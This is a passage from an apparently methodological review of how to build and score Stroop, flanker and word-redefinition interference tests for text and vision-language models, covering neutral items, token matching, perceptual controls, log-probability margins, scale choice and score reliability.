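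The antonym items break this pattern. Their figure of 0.026 is not reliably different from zero, and its 95 percent interval, from −0.017 to 0.070, lies below the intervals for the other three kinds. This null result matters because Wang considers antonyms the closest equivalent to the Stroop task. One possible reason for it is that "big" is itself closely associated with "small", so the familiar meaning supports both answers. Another is that the antonym prompts asked for a synonym, while the others asked for a related word. Wang acknowledges that the experiment can't separate the effect of the question from the effect of the antonyms. Either way, the antonym items show that a model can have congruency-style interference without any sign that a stronger habit increases it.

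### A rival task, a rival answer or a rival meaning

The three tests differ in what competes with the correct answer. In the colour-label test, the competitor is meant to be a rival task, reading the word. Because a model can switch to that task entirely, this test is the most suitable of the three for studying a lost goal. However, nobody has yet shown that models read the word by default on these items.

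In the letter flanker task, the competing response is another answer from the same task. A model that responds to the flankers may have lost the instruction to use the middle letter, or it may have kept the instruction and miscounted the letters. The high scores on congruent trials make it unlikely that the models lost track of which letters went with which reply.

In Wang's test, a glossary definition competes with a word's usual meaning. The model has to name a related word under either meaning, and "hospital" would be a sensible reply in any other context. A preference for "hospital" could mean that the model disregarded the glossary, or that it used the glossary but the old association outweighed it. The small carry-over of prior preferences points to the second explanation for most items. The experiment therefore provides a good deal of evidence about cases where an old association outweighs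 a new definition, but little about whether models hold on to an instruction, because each prompt is short and the definition comes right before the question.

A colour-label test could measure the habit as Wang does. The tester would first present each item with an instruction that favours neither feature, such as "Reply with one colour", and record which colour the model is more likely to give. Only the items for which this is the colour named by the word would then count as tests of a prepotent response.

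### Neutral items and matched answers

The right neutral item depends on which competitor it is meant to remove. Zhang and colleagues replaced the colour word with a row of hash signs, which removes both the rival colour and the rival task, because there is no word to read. *The role of inhibitory control in garden-path sentence processing* (2024), a study of bilingual people, used words unrelated to colour. A word such as "chair" removes the rival colour but can still be read, so the rival task remains.

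The difference helps testers detect a lost goal. A model that has switched from naming the colour to reading the word will answer "chair", which no colour preference could explain. The tester has to allow that answer. If the software restricts the model to colour names, a model that is reading the word will have to pick a colour, and the tester will lose the evidence. A small set of items can cover the possibilities.

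| Item | Instruction | Correct answer | What the item tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| word: ####, colour: red | Name the colour | red | Naming the label with nothing to read |
| word: chair, colour: red | Name the colour | red | Resisting the habit of reading |
| word: green, colour: red | Name the colour | red | Resisting reading and a rival colour |
| word: red, colour: red | Name the colour | red | Accuracy when both features agree |
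| word: green, colour: red | Name the word | green | Whether the word is easier to name than the label |

For the first three items, the tester can compare the probabilities of the same two answers, "red" and "green", as with "forest" and "hospital" in both of Wang's versions. Each colour should be the correct answer as often as it is the distractor, because a model may favour some colours over others.

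The neutral words also need checking, because a word that suits one item can be unsuitable for another. "Class" has little to do with forests or hospitals, but it would be a poor control for the item that defines "teacher" as "ocean", where the distractor is "school". Wang chose the neutral words from a pool of six to eight candidates per item and averaged over six, so that no single word determined the baseline.

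Answers also have to match in number of tokens. A model's probability for a three-token word is the product of three probabilities, so longer answers tend to score lower for reasons unrelated to the conflict. Wang used single-token answers where possible and kept each answer's spelling and how it split into tokens the same across conditions. Capital letters can matter as well, since "RED" and "red" are usually different tokens. If an item prints the word in capitals and the ink colour in lower case, a model that answers in lower case can copy the ink colour exactly but has to change the word to lower case, which gives the correct answer a small advantage.

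Numbered options, as in the test by Kean and Boix-Adsera, avoid the problem because the reply is only 1 or 2. They also weaken the conflict, since the model can no longer reply with the distractor's name. With only two options, a tester also cannot tell an intrusion from a guess. Models can be strongly biased toward particular labels, too. In a betting task in CogBattery, 30 of 51 models chose the same letter on at least 90 percent of their bets, even after Hou and colleagues swapped the letters for high and low bets.

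Option labels can be confused with the answers. In another task, Kean and Boix-Adsera asked models which of three digits differed from the others. They labelled the options A and B because, with numbered options, a reply of "1" could have meant either the first option or the digit 1.

Each character in a flanker row needs to reach the model separately. Tokenisers, the programs that divide text into tokens, often merge repeated symbols, so a model may receive several arrows or letters as one token. De Langis and colleagues checked that no two letters in their rows shared a token. The check has to cover the whole row, because a symbol that is a single token on its own may merge with its neighbours.

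### A checklist for new items

1. Decide whether the competitor is a task, an answer or a meaning, and write down the reply that each possible failure would produce. If two failures would always produce the same reply, add items that separate them.

2. Test the parts before the conflict. A model should be able to name a colour label on its own, give the direction of a single arrow and find the middle letter of a row. Report models that fail these checks separately, so that their results don't dilute the average.

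3. Measure which answer the model prefers when the instruction favours neither, and run the task in the opposite direction. A stronger preference for the distractor should go with more interference.

4. Make each neutral item from a conflict item by changing only the distracting feature, everywhere it appears. Use several neutral words and make sure that none is related to either answer.

5. Keep the same pair of answers across conditions, with the same spelling, capitals and number of tokens. Repeat the token check for every model, since tokenisers differ.

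6. Vary the order of the word and the label, and swap any option labels. Balance the worked examples too. In the flanker prompt that de Langis and colleagues published, both examples have C in the middle and A as the correct reply, which could encourage a model to answer A.

7. Write several versions of the instructions and report the spread of scores as well as the average. In the letter flanker, accuracy varied considerably from one version to another.

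8. Ask for the correct answer. Leave out the names of the conditions and any request to behave like a person.

9. Give people the same text before comparing them with models. Hou and colleagues took their human scores from the original timed tasks with coloured ink and arrows on a screen, so the gap between 55.5 and 92.5 percent reflects the change of format as well as the difference between models and people.

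## Building the conflict in images

Vision-language models take images as well as text, so a tester can show them the original Stroop and flanker displays. The word GREEN can appear in red ink, so the colour is a property of the letters instead of a second word to copy. The model can find the middle of a flanker row by position, without counting characters.

Images also add new ways to fail. Most vision-language models join an image encoder, which turns a picture into lists of numbers, to a language model, which receives those numbers along with the instruction. The encoder may not capture the word, so there is no conflict. It may capture the ink colour poorly. Or it may capture both, but the language model may receive or use only one. The final answer alone often doesn't show which happened.

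### Words in coloured ink

Teker, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision–Language Models*, printed ten colour words in each of ten inks, giving 10 congruent and 90 incongruent images. Two of their models, CLIP and SigLIP-2, can only score how well a caption fits an image, so the researchers gave them ten captions about the word, such as "The text says RED", and separately ten about the ink, such as "The text is written in red color". They counted the highest-scoring caption in each set as the model's answer.

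| Model | Correct word, incongruent images | Correct ink, incongruent images |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 97.8% | 20.0% |
| SigLIP-2 | 100% | 5.6% |

Both models got all ten congruent images right, but so would a model that only read the words. CLIP's result replicated on a larger set of 23,338 images with varied backgrounds and colours, where it scored 99.5 percent on the word and 15.9 percent on the ink colour.

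These errors cannot come from losing track of a goal, because CLIP never receives an instruction. To check whether they come from poor colour perception, Teker and colleagues replaced the colour words with scrambled strings such as GRIV. CLIP then chose the ink colour on about 78 percent of 500 images, so it can identify ink colours fairly well.

In another control, the researchers printed the nonsense word "zarp" in all ten inks and added "zarp" to the list of possible colours. CLIP chose "zarp" every time. "Zarp" doesn't name a colour, so its meaning could not have competed with the ink. CLIP apparently chooses whichever caption contains the printed string. None of the captions contained the scrambled words, so the recovery with those words may have come partly from removing the matching caption, and not only from removing the word's meaning.

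CLIP's errors also depended on whether it could read the word. On incongruent images, its answer matched the word 88 percent of the time at high contrast and 68 percent at low contrast. When the letters blended into the background, it named the colour every time. A model can therefore get a perfect score on a Stroop test simply because it cannot read the word.

### Where the encoder meets the language model

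Teker and colleagues also tested six models that write their own answers, all from 2024 or earlier. They asked, "What color is the word in this image?", which could mean the ink colour or the colour the word names. On incongruent images, Kosmos-2 never gave the ink colour, while InstructBLIP gave only the ink colour 28.9 percent of the time and LLaVA 54.4 percent. Qwen2-VL, which got more specific questions, scored 31.1 percent with one wording and 60.0 percent with another.

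BLIP-2 named both the word and the ink colour on 31.1 percent of the incongruent images, with answers such as "The word BLUE is written in red". On those images, at least, the language model had received both. A scorer that accepted only one colour would have missed this. Whether such an answer is correct depends on the question, so testers should record it separately from an intrusion error.

The encoder's preference doesn't determine the model's final answer. LLaVA uses a larger version of the CLIP encoder, yet it named the ink on more than half of the incongruent images. InstructBLIP has the same language model as LLaVA, Vicuna-7B, but a different encoder, and it named the ink about half as often. BLIP-2 shares InstructBLIP's type of encoder but has a different language model, and it gave many more double answers. These models also differ in training, so the comparisons don't isolate the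 effect of any one component. That would require changing one component and keeping the rest the same.

### Misleading labels on photographs

In *Machine Psychophysics*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave 108 vision-language models Stroop tasks in seven colours and flanker tasks with letters and digits. Every question had two possible answers. They later expanded the benchmark, with Bingyang Wang and Yijiang Li as lead authors, to seven types of task (4,410 tasks by their count) and tested 47 models.

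The new tasks put the conflict in more realistic pictures. Some show an object or animal with the wrong name, such as a backpack marked "umbrella" or a photograph of a zebra with the word "horse". Others mislabel a property, such as a fancy cake marked "plain". A third group contradicts common knowledge, such as a picture of a dolphin in the mountains.

For some of the object pictures, the researchers had an image generator make a photorealistic scene and add a sentence that misnamed the object. They then had it replace only the name with the correct one, keeping the lettering and position the same. This produces an incongruent and a congruent picture that should differ in one word. A tester still has to compare the pairs, because a generator can alter other details while editing.

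The table gives average accuracy for some of the ordinary tasks, meaning those with a single conflict.

| Task | Congruent | Incongruent | Reliable difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stroop, naming the ink | 96.8% | 93.1% | No |
| Flanker, letters | 87.3% | 86.0% | No |
| Flanker, digits | 85.9% | 82.4% | Yes |
| Wrong word over a photograph | 97.7% | 81.3% | Yes |
| Wrong sentence below a photograph | 97.6% | 81.0% | Yes |
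| Wrong label for a property | 97.1% | 56.2% | Yes |
| Scene that contradicts common knowledge | 95.1% | 69.4% | Yes |

The realistic pictures misled the models far more than coloured words did. But the large effect for properties is hard to interpret, because whether a cake is fancy or plain is partly a matter of judgement, and a matching label supplies the answer. The table has no scores for the same pictures without labels, so some of the 41-point gap may come from correct labels helping. The scenes that contradict common knowledge test a different kind of conflict. The wrong answer comes from what the model learned in training, as in Wang's test with redefined words, so nothing in the picture has to name it.

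The overall averages are harder still to interpret. For ordinary tasks, Luo and colleagues report 0.852 on congruent trials and 0.567 on incongruent ones. But every type of ordinary task in their breakdown has a congruent score of at least 0.859, so no weighted average of them could be 0.852. Nine of the ten incongruent scores are at least 0.694, also above the reported average. The two sets of figures may cover different models. The number of tasks is unclear too, because the three realistic types alone add up to 4,410 and all seven types to 7,142. The breakdown is more useful than the averages because it shows which kinds of conflict lower the models' scores.

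### Squared tasks

Many models do so well on ordinary Stroop displays that the task cannot distinguish between them. Luo and colleagues therefore added "squared" tasks, which have one conflict in the target and another in the answer options. Burgoyne et al. (2023) developed this design in *Nature and Measurement of Attention Control* to measure differences between people.

In Stroop Squared, a coloured target word appears above two other coloured words, which are the options. The correct option is the one whose meaning matches the target's ink colour. If the target is RED in blue ink, the answer is the option that reads BLUE, whatever its own ink. In Flanker Squared, the correct option is the one whose middle character matches the target's outer characters.

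There are four types of trial. The last two columns of the table show what would happen if someone ignored the rule and matched words with words or inks with inks.

| Trial type | Target | Correct option | Wrong option | Matching words | Matching inks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully congruent | BLUE in blue | BLUE in blue | RED in red | Right | Right |
| Only the target congruent | BLUE in blue | BLUE in red | RED in blue | Right | Wrong |
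| Only the options congruent | RED in blue | BLUE in blue | RED in red | Wrong | Right |
| Fully incongruent | RED in blue | BLUE in red | RED in blue | Wrong | Wrong |

On fully incongruent trials, the wrong option is an exact copy of the target. A model that ignored the rule and always picked the option most like the target would get all of these trials wrong and all of the fully congruent ones right.

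In the expanded benchmark, average accuracy on squared tasks fell from 0.634 on fully congruent trials to 0.297 on fully incongruent ones, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing. A simple calculation shows how far copying could explain these scores. Let *k* be the share of trials on which a model follows the rule and *m* the share on which it picks the copy, and suppose it guesses on the rest. Then

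accuracy on fully congruent trials = *k* + *m* + (1 − *k* − *m*) ÷ 2

accuracy on fully incongruent trials = *k* + (1 − *k* − *m*) ÷ 2

Adding the two gives 1 + *k*, and subtracting the second from the first gives *m*. The reported averages sum to 0.931, so *k* is about −0.07 and *m* about 0.34. A share cannot be negative, but replies that name neither option would pull the total below 1. The averages therefore look like those of models that pick the look-alike about a third of the time and otherwise guess. The separate scores for Stroop and flanker displays, which total between 0.89 and 0.96, are consistent with this. Individual models may have done better than the average.

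Scores on the other two trial types suggest what the models were matching. In the original set of 108 models, Stroop Squared scores were higher when only the target was congruent, as expected if the models matched words with words. Flanker Squared scores were higher when only the options were congruent, as expected if the models matched the outer characters of the target with those of the options. In both tasks, the models seem to have matched the more prominent feature.

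A low score on a squared task may mean that the model never understood the rule. Burgoyne et al. gave people a worked example and 30 seconds of practice with feedback before the test, but Luo and colleagues describe the models' results as "zero-shot", meaning that the models got no examples. A fairer test would include a worked example of each trial type and report the four scores separately.

### Does a larger model resemble a person with more time?

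Luo and colleagues draw a broader conclusion from the below-chance scores by comparing their results with a human experiment that controlled how long people had to process a display. They treat a model's number of parameters as the counterpart of this time.

In that experiment, Lee, Sellers and colleagues (*The forced‑response method*, 2025) had 126 people press a key exactly when a countdown ended. A row of arrows appeared at an unpredictable point in the countdown's last second, so some trials left people almost no time to look at it. With less than about 200 milliseconds to look, they guessed. Between 236 and 415 milliseconds, they did worse than chance on incongruent rows because they were responding to the flankers. By 750 milliseconds they had largely recovered, and answered correctly on 91.2 percent of incongruent rows and 96.4 percent of congruent ones.

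Luo and colleagues found a similar sequence across model sizes. On ordinary tasks, most models of roughly 3 to 30 billion parameters were close to perfect on congruent trials and below chance on incongruent ones, while the largest models, with around 100 billion, were close to perfect on both. On squared tasks, the smallest models performed at chance, while the large ones did fairly well on fully congruent trials and fell below chance on fully incongruent ones. The researchers argue that the squared tasks need more resources, so large models doing them are at a stage that people pass through early in a trial. They see this as evidence that something like human cognitive control has emerged in the models.

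The comparison has some merit. A model that reliably scores below chance is not purely guessing, because it has to process the distractor to keep choosing it. The pattern also shifts on the harder tasks in the direction the researchers would predict.

But comparing different models does not show what happens within a trial. Lee and colleagues gave each person different amounts of time, so the same people who followed the flankers at 350 milliseconds resisted them at 750. This shows that they had the goal but needed time to apply it. A small model that follows the flankers has no such later stage, at least when it answers directly. A larger model may succeed because it had better training data, a sharper image encoder or more practice in following instructions. A series of models could therefore go from guessing to following the distractor to answering correctly without any of them resolving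 a conflict.

The sequence also differs from the human one at the start. People with the least time guess on both kinds of trial, but the smallest models were near perfect on ordinary congruent trials and near zero on incongruent ones. Luo and colleagues suggest that these models have a strong bias towards one kind of processing. Such a bias would explain the mid-sized models' results equally well, without requiring a goal that competes with the distractor. The dip is also missing from the later breakdown's averages for ordinary Stroop and flanker tasks, where incongruent accuracy was 82 to 94 percent.

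Accuracy below chance is good evidence that the distractor controls the answer. To show a conflict, a tester would also need evidence that the instruction favored a different answer. The test could come closer to the human experiment by keeping the model the same and varying how much reasoning it may write before it answers. If the model followed the flankers with a short limit and the middle letter with a longer one, the result would at least show a recovery within one system. Comparing sizes within a single model family, with the same encoder and training data, would also rule out some other explanations.

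### Running the task in reverse

Stroop's comparison of naming the ink with reading the word is easier to repeat with images than with text, because both tasks can use the same picture. CLIP and SigLIP-2 show the asymmetry that Stroop found in people. CLIP's accuracy was 80 points lower on incongruent images than on congruent ones when it chose between captions naming the ink color, but only about 2 points lower when it chose between captions naming the written word. The corresponding drops for SigLIP-2 were 94 points and zero.

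On average, the models in the expanded benchmark gave little sign that reading was the stronger habit. Their accuracy fell from 96.8 to 93.1 percent when they named the ink and from 95.3 to 93.8 percent when they read the word. The loss was larger for naming the ink, as expected, but neither loss was reliably different from zero. A tester would need to compare the two tasks separately for each model, because a bias towards words in some models and towards colours in others could cancel out in the average.

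In the reverse flanker task, the model must report the outer letters and ignore the middle one. A model that does both the standard and reverse tasks correctly can locate the middle and outer letters and follow either instruction. If it succeeds only on the reverse task, reporting the outer letters may be its dominant response, or the middle letter may be hard to make out.

Another way to measure prepotence is to give an instruction that leaves the choice open. *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) used a line drawing of a cat with "DOG" written across it and asked seven models to name the animal they saw. Six answered "dog" in all 50 trials. The seventh, Grok 4 Fast, answered "cat" in 12 of 50 trials in English and in none in Chinese. The instruction did not tell the models to ignore the word, so their answers show a preference and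 cannot count as goal neglect. Fifty trials with one sparse drawing are also weak evidence about other pictures. The natural next step would be to tell the same models to ignore the writing and see how many answers change.

### Perceptual checks to run first

A model may give the wrong colour because it has no precise name for the right one. Zhao, Huang and colleagues built a Stroop benchmark with 59 colour names, including fine distinctions such as navy and blue, in *What Color Is the Text?* (2025). They tested 16 models, running the commercial ones in April and May 2026. On average across the benchmark, the models gave the exact colour 6.3 percent of the time. When the researchers grouped the names into 11 basic colours, accuracy rose to 38.4 percent, and 21.6 percent of answers still matched the word.

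In a separate colour-naming check, Qwen3-VL-8B named 8.5 percent of the colours correctly when the list had 59 names and 100 percent when it had 11. InternVL3.5-8B named only 18.2 percent correctly with the 11-name list. With that list, a low score on incongruent trials could therefore reflect poor colour naming in InternVL3.5-8B, but probably not in Qwen3-VL-8B.

Zhao and colleagues dealt with this partly by separating intrusion errors from other wrong colours. GPT-5.2 got 7.5 percent of one set of harder images exactly right but answered with the printed word on 13.5 percent, so most of its errors were other colours. When the researchers moved the question from the prompt into the picture, above the coloured word, GPT-5.2's intrusions rose to 25.0 percent and DeepSeek-VL2-27B's rose from 3.5 to 62.5 percent. The picture then contained "What color is the text?" followed by a colour name,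 which a model could take for a question and its answer. It also contained two pieces of text, one in black. Testers who want a plain Stroop task should keep the question out of the image.

In another analysis, the researchers kept only the images whose colour a model had named correctly when the question was in the prompt. When the question was in the picture instead, five models together answered with the word on 51.9 percent of these images (95 percent interval 35.4 to 66.8). This is strong evidence that many of the intrusions did not come from an inability to name the colour. But Qwen3-VL-8B mostly gave other wrong colours, on 71 percent of the easier images and 87 percent of the harder ones. One correct answer may have been partly luck, so an item should pass only if the model names its colour correctly several times. It is also better to run this check with neutral words, because choosing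 items from incongruent trials favours those on which the model has already resisted the word.

Luo and colleagues also tested the parts of their displays separately, using single coloured squares, neutral words matched in length to the colour words, and questions about what was on the left or right. The models averaged 85 percent on these controls, which the researchers describe as at or near ceiling, but the weaker models could still have had perceptual failures. An average doesn't show whether an individual model can perceive the displays, so each model should pass the checks below on the colours, letters and layouts that its conflict trials will use.

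| Check | What to show | What a failure would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | A plain square in each ink colour | The model cannot see or name the colour |
| Colour of thin shapes | A neutral word, such as "car", in each ink | The model can name a patch but not the colour of letters |
| Legibility | Each colour word in black, at the same size and font | The word may not compete with the ink at all |
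| Single characters | Each flanker letter alone, at its final size | The letter is too small or unclear |
| Position | A row of different letters, asking for the middle one | The model cannot locate the target |
| Reply format | A congruent trial with the answer options in both orders | The model favours one option or does not follow the format |

The position check is worth running at several spacings. Image encoders commonly divide a picture into small squares, so the middle letter may share a square with its neighbours. If a model can report the middle letter only when the row is widely spaced, its errors on tightly spaced rows may come from the encoder's resolution. The tester should then use the wider spacing for the conflict trials, or make the whole row larger.

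## Scoring interference without reaction times

Most human evidence on these tasks consists of reaction times, and a language model has no comparable delay. It produces each token in a forward pass, a single run of the input through all its layers that ends with a probability for every possible next token. For inputs of the same length, a pass takes about as much calculation on a congruent trial as on an incongruent one. The user's wait for a reply depends on the hardware, the server load and the number of tokens in the reply.

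Reaction time is an imperfect measure even in people. In their paper on the expanded image benchmark, *Increasing Computation Resolves Conflicts in Vision Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) point out that people choose their own balance between speed and accuracy. A fast, careless person can therefore look more efficient than a slow, careful one. The measures that replace it for models have different weaknesses and can give conflicting results for the same model.

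### Accuracy and intrusion errors

Accuracy can be scored from the model's reply alone, so it works even for commercial models that reveal nothing else. But it shows a conflict only when the conflict changes the answer, and it does not separate one kind of error from another. In the coloured-word test by Teker and colleagues, the model GIT named neither the ink colour nor the word on 18.9 percent of incongruent images. It also gave off-target replies to two of the ten congruent images, so some of its errors probably had nothing to do with the conflict.

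In *A Two-Stage Statistical Framework for Evaluating Associative Interference in Large Language Models*, Cohen and Kincaid (2026) address a similar problem in a test of bias. They model whether a reply follows the required format separately from whether the answer fits the task. Stroop trials can be scored the same way. Suppose a model gives a usable answer on 60 of 100 incongruent trials, and 57 of those answers are right. Its accuracy is 95 percent on usable answers but 57 percent on all the trials, and a reader needs both figures.

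The intrusion rate is more specific to the conflict, but it needs a baseline, because a model that guesses among four colours will name the distractor about a quarter of the time. The baseline can be how often the model names each of the other wrong colours. If it names the distractor on 20 of 100 trials and each of the two other wrong colours on 3, guessing would explain about 3 of the 20 intrusions, leaving about 17 unexplained.

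The denominator also affects the comparison. A model with 9 intrusions among 10 errors has a higher share of intrusions than one with 20 among 40, but the second model names the distractor more than twice as often. Neither version of the score captures trials on which the model almost named the distractor.

### The log-probability margin

The log-probability margin can register those trials. With natural logarithms, and with the correct answer as the target, it is

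*S* = log P(target) − log P(distractor)

Interference is then the average margin on the matched neutral prompts minus the margin on the conflict prompt:

interference = mean neutral *S* − conflict *S*

In Wang's glossary example, Gemma 2 2B Instruct favoured "forest" over "hospital" by a margin of 16.78 when the redefined word was "class" and 8.03 when it was "doctor". With "class" as the only neutral word, interference is 16.78 − 8.03 = 8.75.

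A difference in log probabilities corresponds to a ratio of probabilities. "Forest" was about 19 million times as likely as "hospital" in the neutral prompt and about 3,000 times as likely in the conflict prompt. The old meaning of "doctor" reduced the odds by a factor of about 6,300, but "forest" remained far more likely than "hospital".

The distractor scores higher than the target only when the interference is larger than the neutral margin. Suppose a conflict lowers the margin by 4 in each of two models. The model with a neutral margin of 10 still answers correctly, but the model with a neutral margin of 3 does not. Their accuracy differs because the second model started with a smaller margin, even though the distractor affected both equally.

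The margin has several limits of its own:

- It ignores all other replies, so the tester should also check how much probability the two answers have together.
- It requires access to the probabilities, and software often reports only the most likely tokens. When Hou and colleagues looked for two answer options among the 20 most likely tokens in another of their tasks, only 41 of 51 models had both there on at least half of the items.
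- It suits reasoning models poorly. By the time such a model gives its answer, its written steps have usually settled the matter, and the margin at that point mostly reflects what it has just written.
- Its size depends on how sharply a model concentrates its probabilities. If every margin in a model doubled, its preference between the two answers would stay the same but its interference would double. Dividing interference by the neutral margin removes this effect. In the "doctor" example, the conflict removed 52 percent of the margin. The ratio becomes unstable when the neutral margin is close to zero.

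When an answer has several tokens, the tester must also choose whether to sum or average their log-probabilities. Wang tried both on 44 combinations of model and item type, and the effect changed direction in one, Mistral 7B Instruct on antonyms, where interference was 0.34 with sums and −0.59 with averages.

### The length of written reasoning

The number of tokens a reasoning model writes before answering looks more like a reaction time, because the model can write more when a question is harder. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) summarises the best-known result, from de Varda and colleagues. Across seven reasoning tasks, the number of tokens DeepSeek-R1 wrote correlated with human response times at 0.97 when each task was one data point. Across the items within a task, the correlation averaged 0.57. The lower figure is the relevant one for a Stroop test, which compares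 items within one task.

*Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models* (Lee and Lai, 2025) found that o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 used more tokens when a task went against common associations than when it agreed with them, which is the closest equivalent to a congruency effect. But in the flanker test by de Langis and colleagues, reasoning was no shorter on congruent rows. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) compared reasoning length with human response times on invented words and found no general correspondence.

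The length of a model's output can also reflect how familiar a problem is. Palod and Stechly (2025), in *Performative Thinking?*, trained models on the written steps of a maze-solving algorithm, so the number of steps each maze required was known. On unfamiliar kinds of problem, output length matched the true number of steps only loosely, and mostly on problems close to the training examples. Incongruent items are the best-known kind of Stroop item, so a model might write less about them for that reason alone.

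A long answer may mean that the attempt went wrong for reasons unrelated to the item. *Don't Overthink it* (2025) reports that harder questions drew longer reasoning, but among attempts at the same question, the shorter ones did better. A tester should therefore average answer length over several attempts at each item before comparing conditions.

The prompts should also be equally long. In *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026), item length correlated with human response time at 0.669, and the researchers had to control for it before comparing people with models. Some services also report token counts too coarsely. OpenAI's o3 gave them in blocks of 64, according to *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025), so a conflict that added 20 tokens could easily go unnoticed.

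Many models let users choose a level of reasoning effort, which could be used to vary thinking time. Hu and Wang tried three levels in two open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B. The match with human response times barely changed across levels, but on arithmetic the amount of reasoning barely changed either. The setting seems to have worked as an upper limit that the models rarely reached. Anyone who varies it in a Stroop test should first confirm that it changes how much the model writes.

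### When the scale changes the conclusion

Even with one measure, the size of an effect depends on the scale. *To transform or not to transform* gives an example with reaction times. Younger adults take 600 milliseconds in an easy condition and 700 in a hard one, while older adults take 780 and 910. The older group slows down by 130 milliseconds and the younger group by 100, but both increases are about 17 percent.

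Accuracy raises the same problem, because a percentage point is easier to lose near 50 percent than near 100 percent. A common alternative is log-odds, log(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)), where *p* is the chance of being right. A loss of one unit lowers a model's accuracy from 50 percent to 27 percent, but from 99 percent only to 97.3 percent. The table uses log-odds for two comparisons from the text and image tests.

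| Test | Congruent | Incongruent | Loss in percentage points | Loss in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CogBattery Stroop, models | 92.6% | 55.5% | 37.1 | 2.31 |
| CogBattery Stroop, people | 97.6% | 92.5% | 5.1 | 1.19 |
| Image benchmark, ordinary tasks | 85.2% | 56.7% | 28.5 | 1.48 |
| Image benchmark, squared tasks | 63.4% | 29.7% | 33.7 | 1.41 |

In CogBattery, the misleading word lowered the models' accuracy about seven times as much as people's in percentage points, but only about twice as much in log-odds. Part of this difference arises because the models started from lower accuracy. If people had also started from 92.6 percent and lost the same 1.19 log-odds units, their accuracy would have fallen by 13.5 points instead of 5.1.

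Wang and colleagues conclude that the congruency effect grows when a task contains a second conflict. In the image comparison, this is true in percentage points, but in log-odds the loss is slightly smaller on squared tasks, which have the second conflict. The gap of 0.07 is too small to show that a second conflict reduces the effect. Still, the claim that it amplifies the effect depends on the choice of scale.

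The better scale depends on the question. Percentage points show how many extra mistakes a model will make. Log-odds are better for measuring how strongly the distractor influences the model's answer, provided that a conflict reduces the margin by a similar amount wherever the model starts. If one model does better than another on congruent trials and worse on incongruent ones, its congruency effect is larger on any scale that keeps scores in the same order.

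The figures in the table are log-odds of average accuracies, which can differ considerably from the average of each model's log-odds. Suppose one model's accuracy falls from 99.9 to 99 percent and another's from 80 to 60. Their log-odds fall by 2.31 and 0.98, an average of 1.65. But their average accuracy falls from 89.95 to 79.5 percent, a log-odds loss of only 0.84, which is less than either model's loss. The table therefore shows that the conclusions depend on the choice of scale, but it should not serve as an estimate of the typical model's loss, because that calculation needs each model's scores.

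### Ceilings and floors

A ceiling effect occurs when a test is so easy that scores cannot show a difference. The strongest models now get nearly every simple Stroop item right, so an accuracy loss near zero could mean that the word has no influence or that its influence is too weak to change an answer. *Conflict Adaptation in Vision-Language Models* (Hu, 2025), a study of how models respond to successive conflicts, reports that two models scored 100 percent in every condition while the probabilities they gave the correct answers still differed.

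Hu scored only the log-probability of the correct answer, which also has a ceiling because a probability cannot exceed 1. Suppose the correct answer and the distractor share all the probability. If the distractor's share falls from one in 10,000 to one in 100 million, the log-probability of the correct answer rises by only 0.0001, but the margin doubles from 9.2 to 18.4. The margin can therefore separate models that have reached the ceiling on the other measures, although a difference of this size would rarely show up in their replies.

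Log-odds are undefined for a perfect score because the chance of being wrong is zero. The usual fix is to add 0.5 to the counts of both correct and wrong answers, but this creates a bias when the conditions have different numbers of trials. Teker and colleagues used 10 congruent and 90 incongruent images. A model that got all 100 right would score log(10.5 ÷ 0.5) = 3.04 on congruent images and log(90.5 ÷ 0.5) = 5.20 on incongruent ones, so it would seem to do much better when the word and the ink color disagreed.

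A floor effect can look like perfect control, because a model that guesses on every trial shows no congruency effect. The smallest models in the image benchmark guessed on both kinds of squared trial, so ranking models by congruency effect alone would put them ahead of larger models that had begun to do the task. A model's congruency effect should be compared with others only if the model beats chance on neutral trials as well as congruent ones.

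### Why a robust effect can rank models badly

Almost every group of people shows a Stroop effect, which makes the task look like a good way to find out who is best at resisting distraction. Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017), in *The reliability paradox*, tested this in two groups of students, with about 50 usable participants in each. The students did both tasks twice, three weeks apart, with 240 trials of each type per session. Hedge and colleagues then calculated an intraclass correlation, which measures how consistently a score distinguishes one person from another:

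reliability = variance between people ÷ (variance between people + error variance + variance between sessions)

It is 1 if everyone keeps exactly the same score and close to 0 if the differences between people are mostly noise. The table gives the results for the two groups.

| Score | Stroop | Flanker |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction time, congruent trials | 0.77, 0.72 | 0.74, 0.69 |
| Reaction time, incongruent trials | 0.67, 0.70 | 0.66, 0.62 |
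| Difference in reaction time | 0.60, 0.66 | 0.40, 0.57 |
| Difference in error rate | 0.48, 0.44 | 0.58, 0.72 |

Differences in reaction time between conditions are less reliable than the reaction times themselves. Subtraction removes whatever affects both conditions, such as a person's general speed, but keeps the noise from both. Suppose the variance between people is 100 in each condition and the error variance is 25. Ignoring changes between sessions, each score has a reliability of 100 ÷ 125, or 0.80. If people who are slow in one condition are also slow in the other, the variance between people in the difference might be only 20. The two error variances add up to 50, so the difference has a reliability of 20 ÷ 70, or 0.29.

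In the reliability paradox, small differences between people make an effect easy to detect in a group but hard to use for ranking individuals. Hedge and colleagues stress that such a task can still be a valid measure of the underlying process. *Calibration of cognitive tests to address the reliability paradox for decision-conflict tasks* reports that tasks redesigned to make people process the conflicting information gave reliable individual scores in fewer than 100 trials each.

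Weak and strong language models differ far more than students do, so scores are more reliable in a panel that includes both. Leading models that all score near the ceiling differ little, so a ranking of them could be mostly noise. Running the same prompts twice would not reveal this, because a model set to always choose its most likely token gives nearly the same answers again. The second run has to use different items or wording.

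Wang's results allow such a check, because each of the 11 models saw the same redefinitions in four wordings. The average effect was robust, with intervals above zero in 42 of the 44 combinations of model and wording, but the ranking of the models changed with the wording. Mistral 7B Instruct had the most interference when the definition was the rule of a game (5.00) and the second least when it came from a glossary (0.87). Gemma 2 9B had the second least with the game rule (1.68) and the most with the technical document (3.23).

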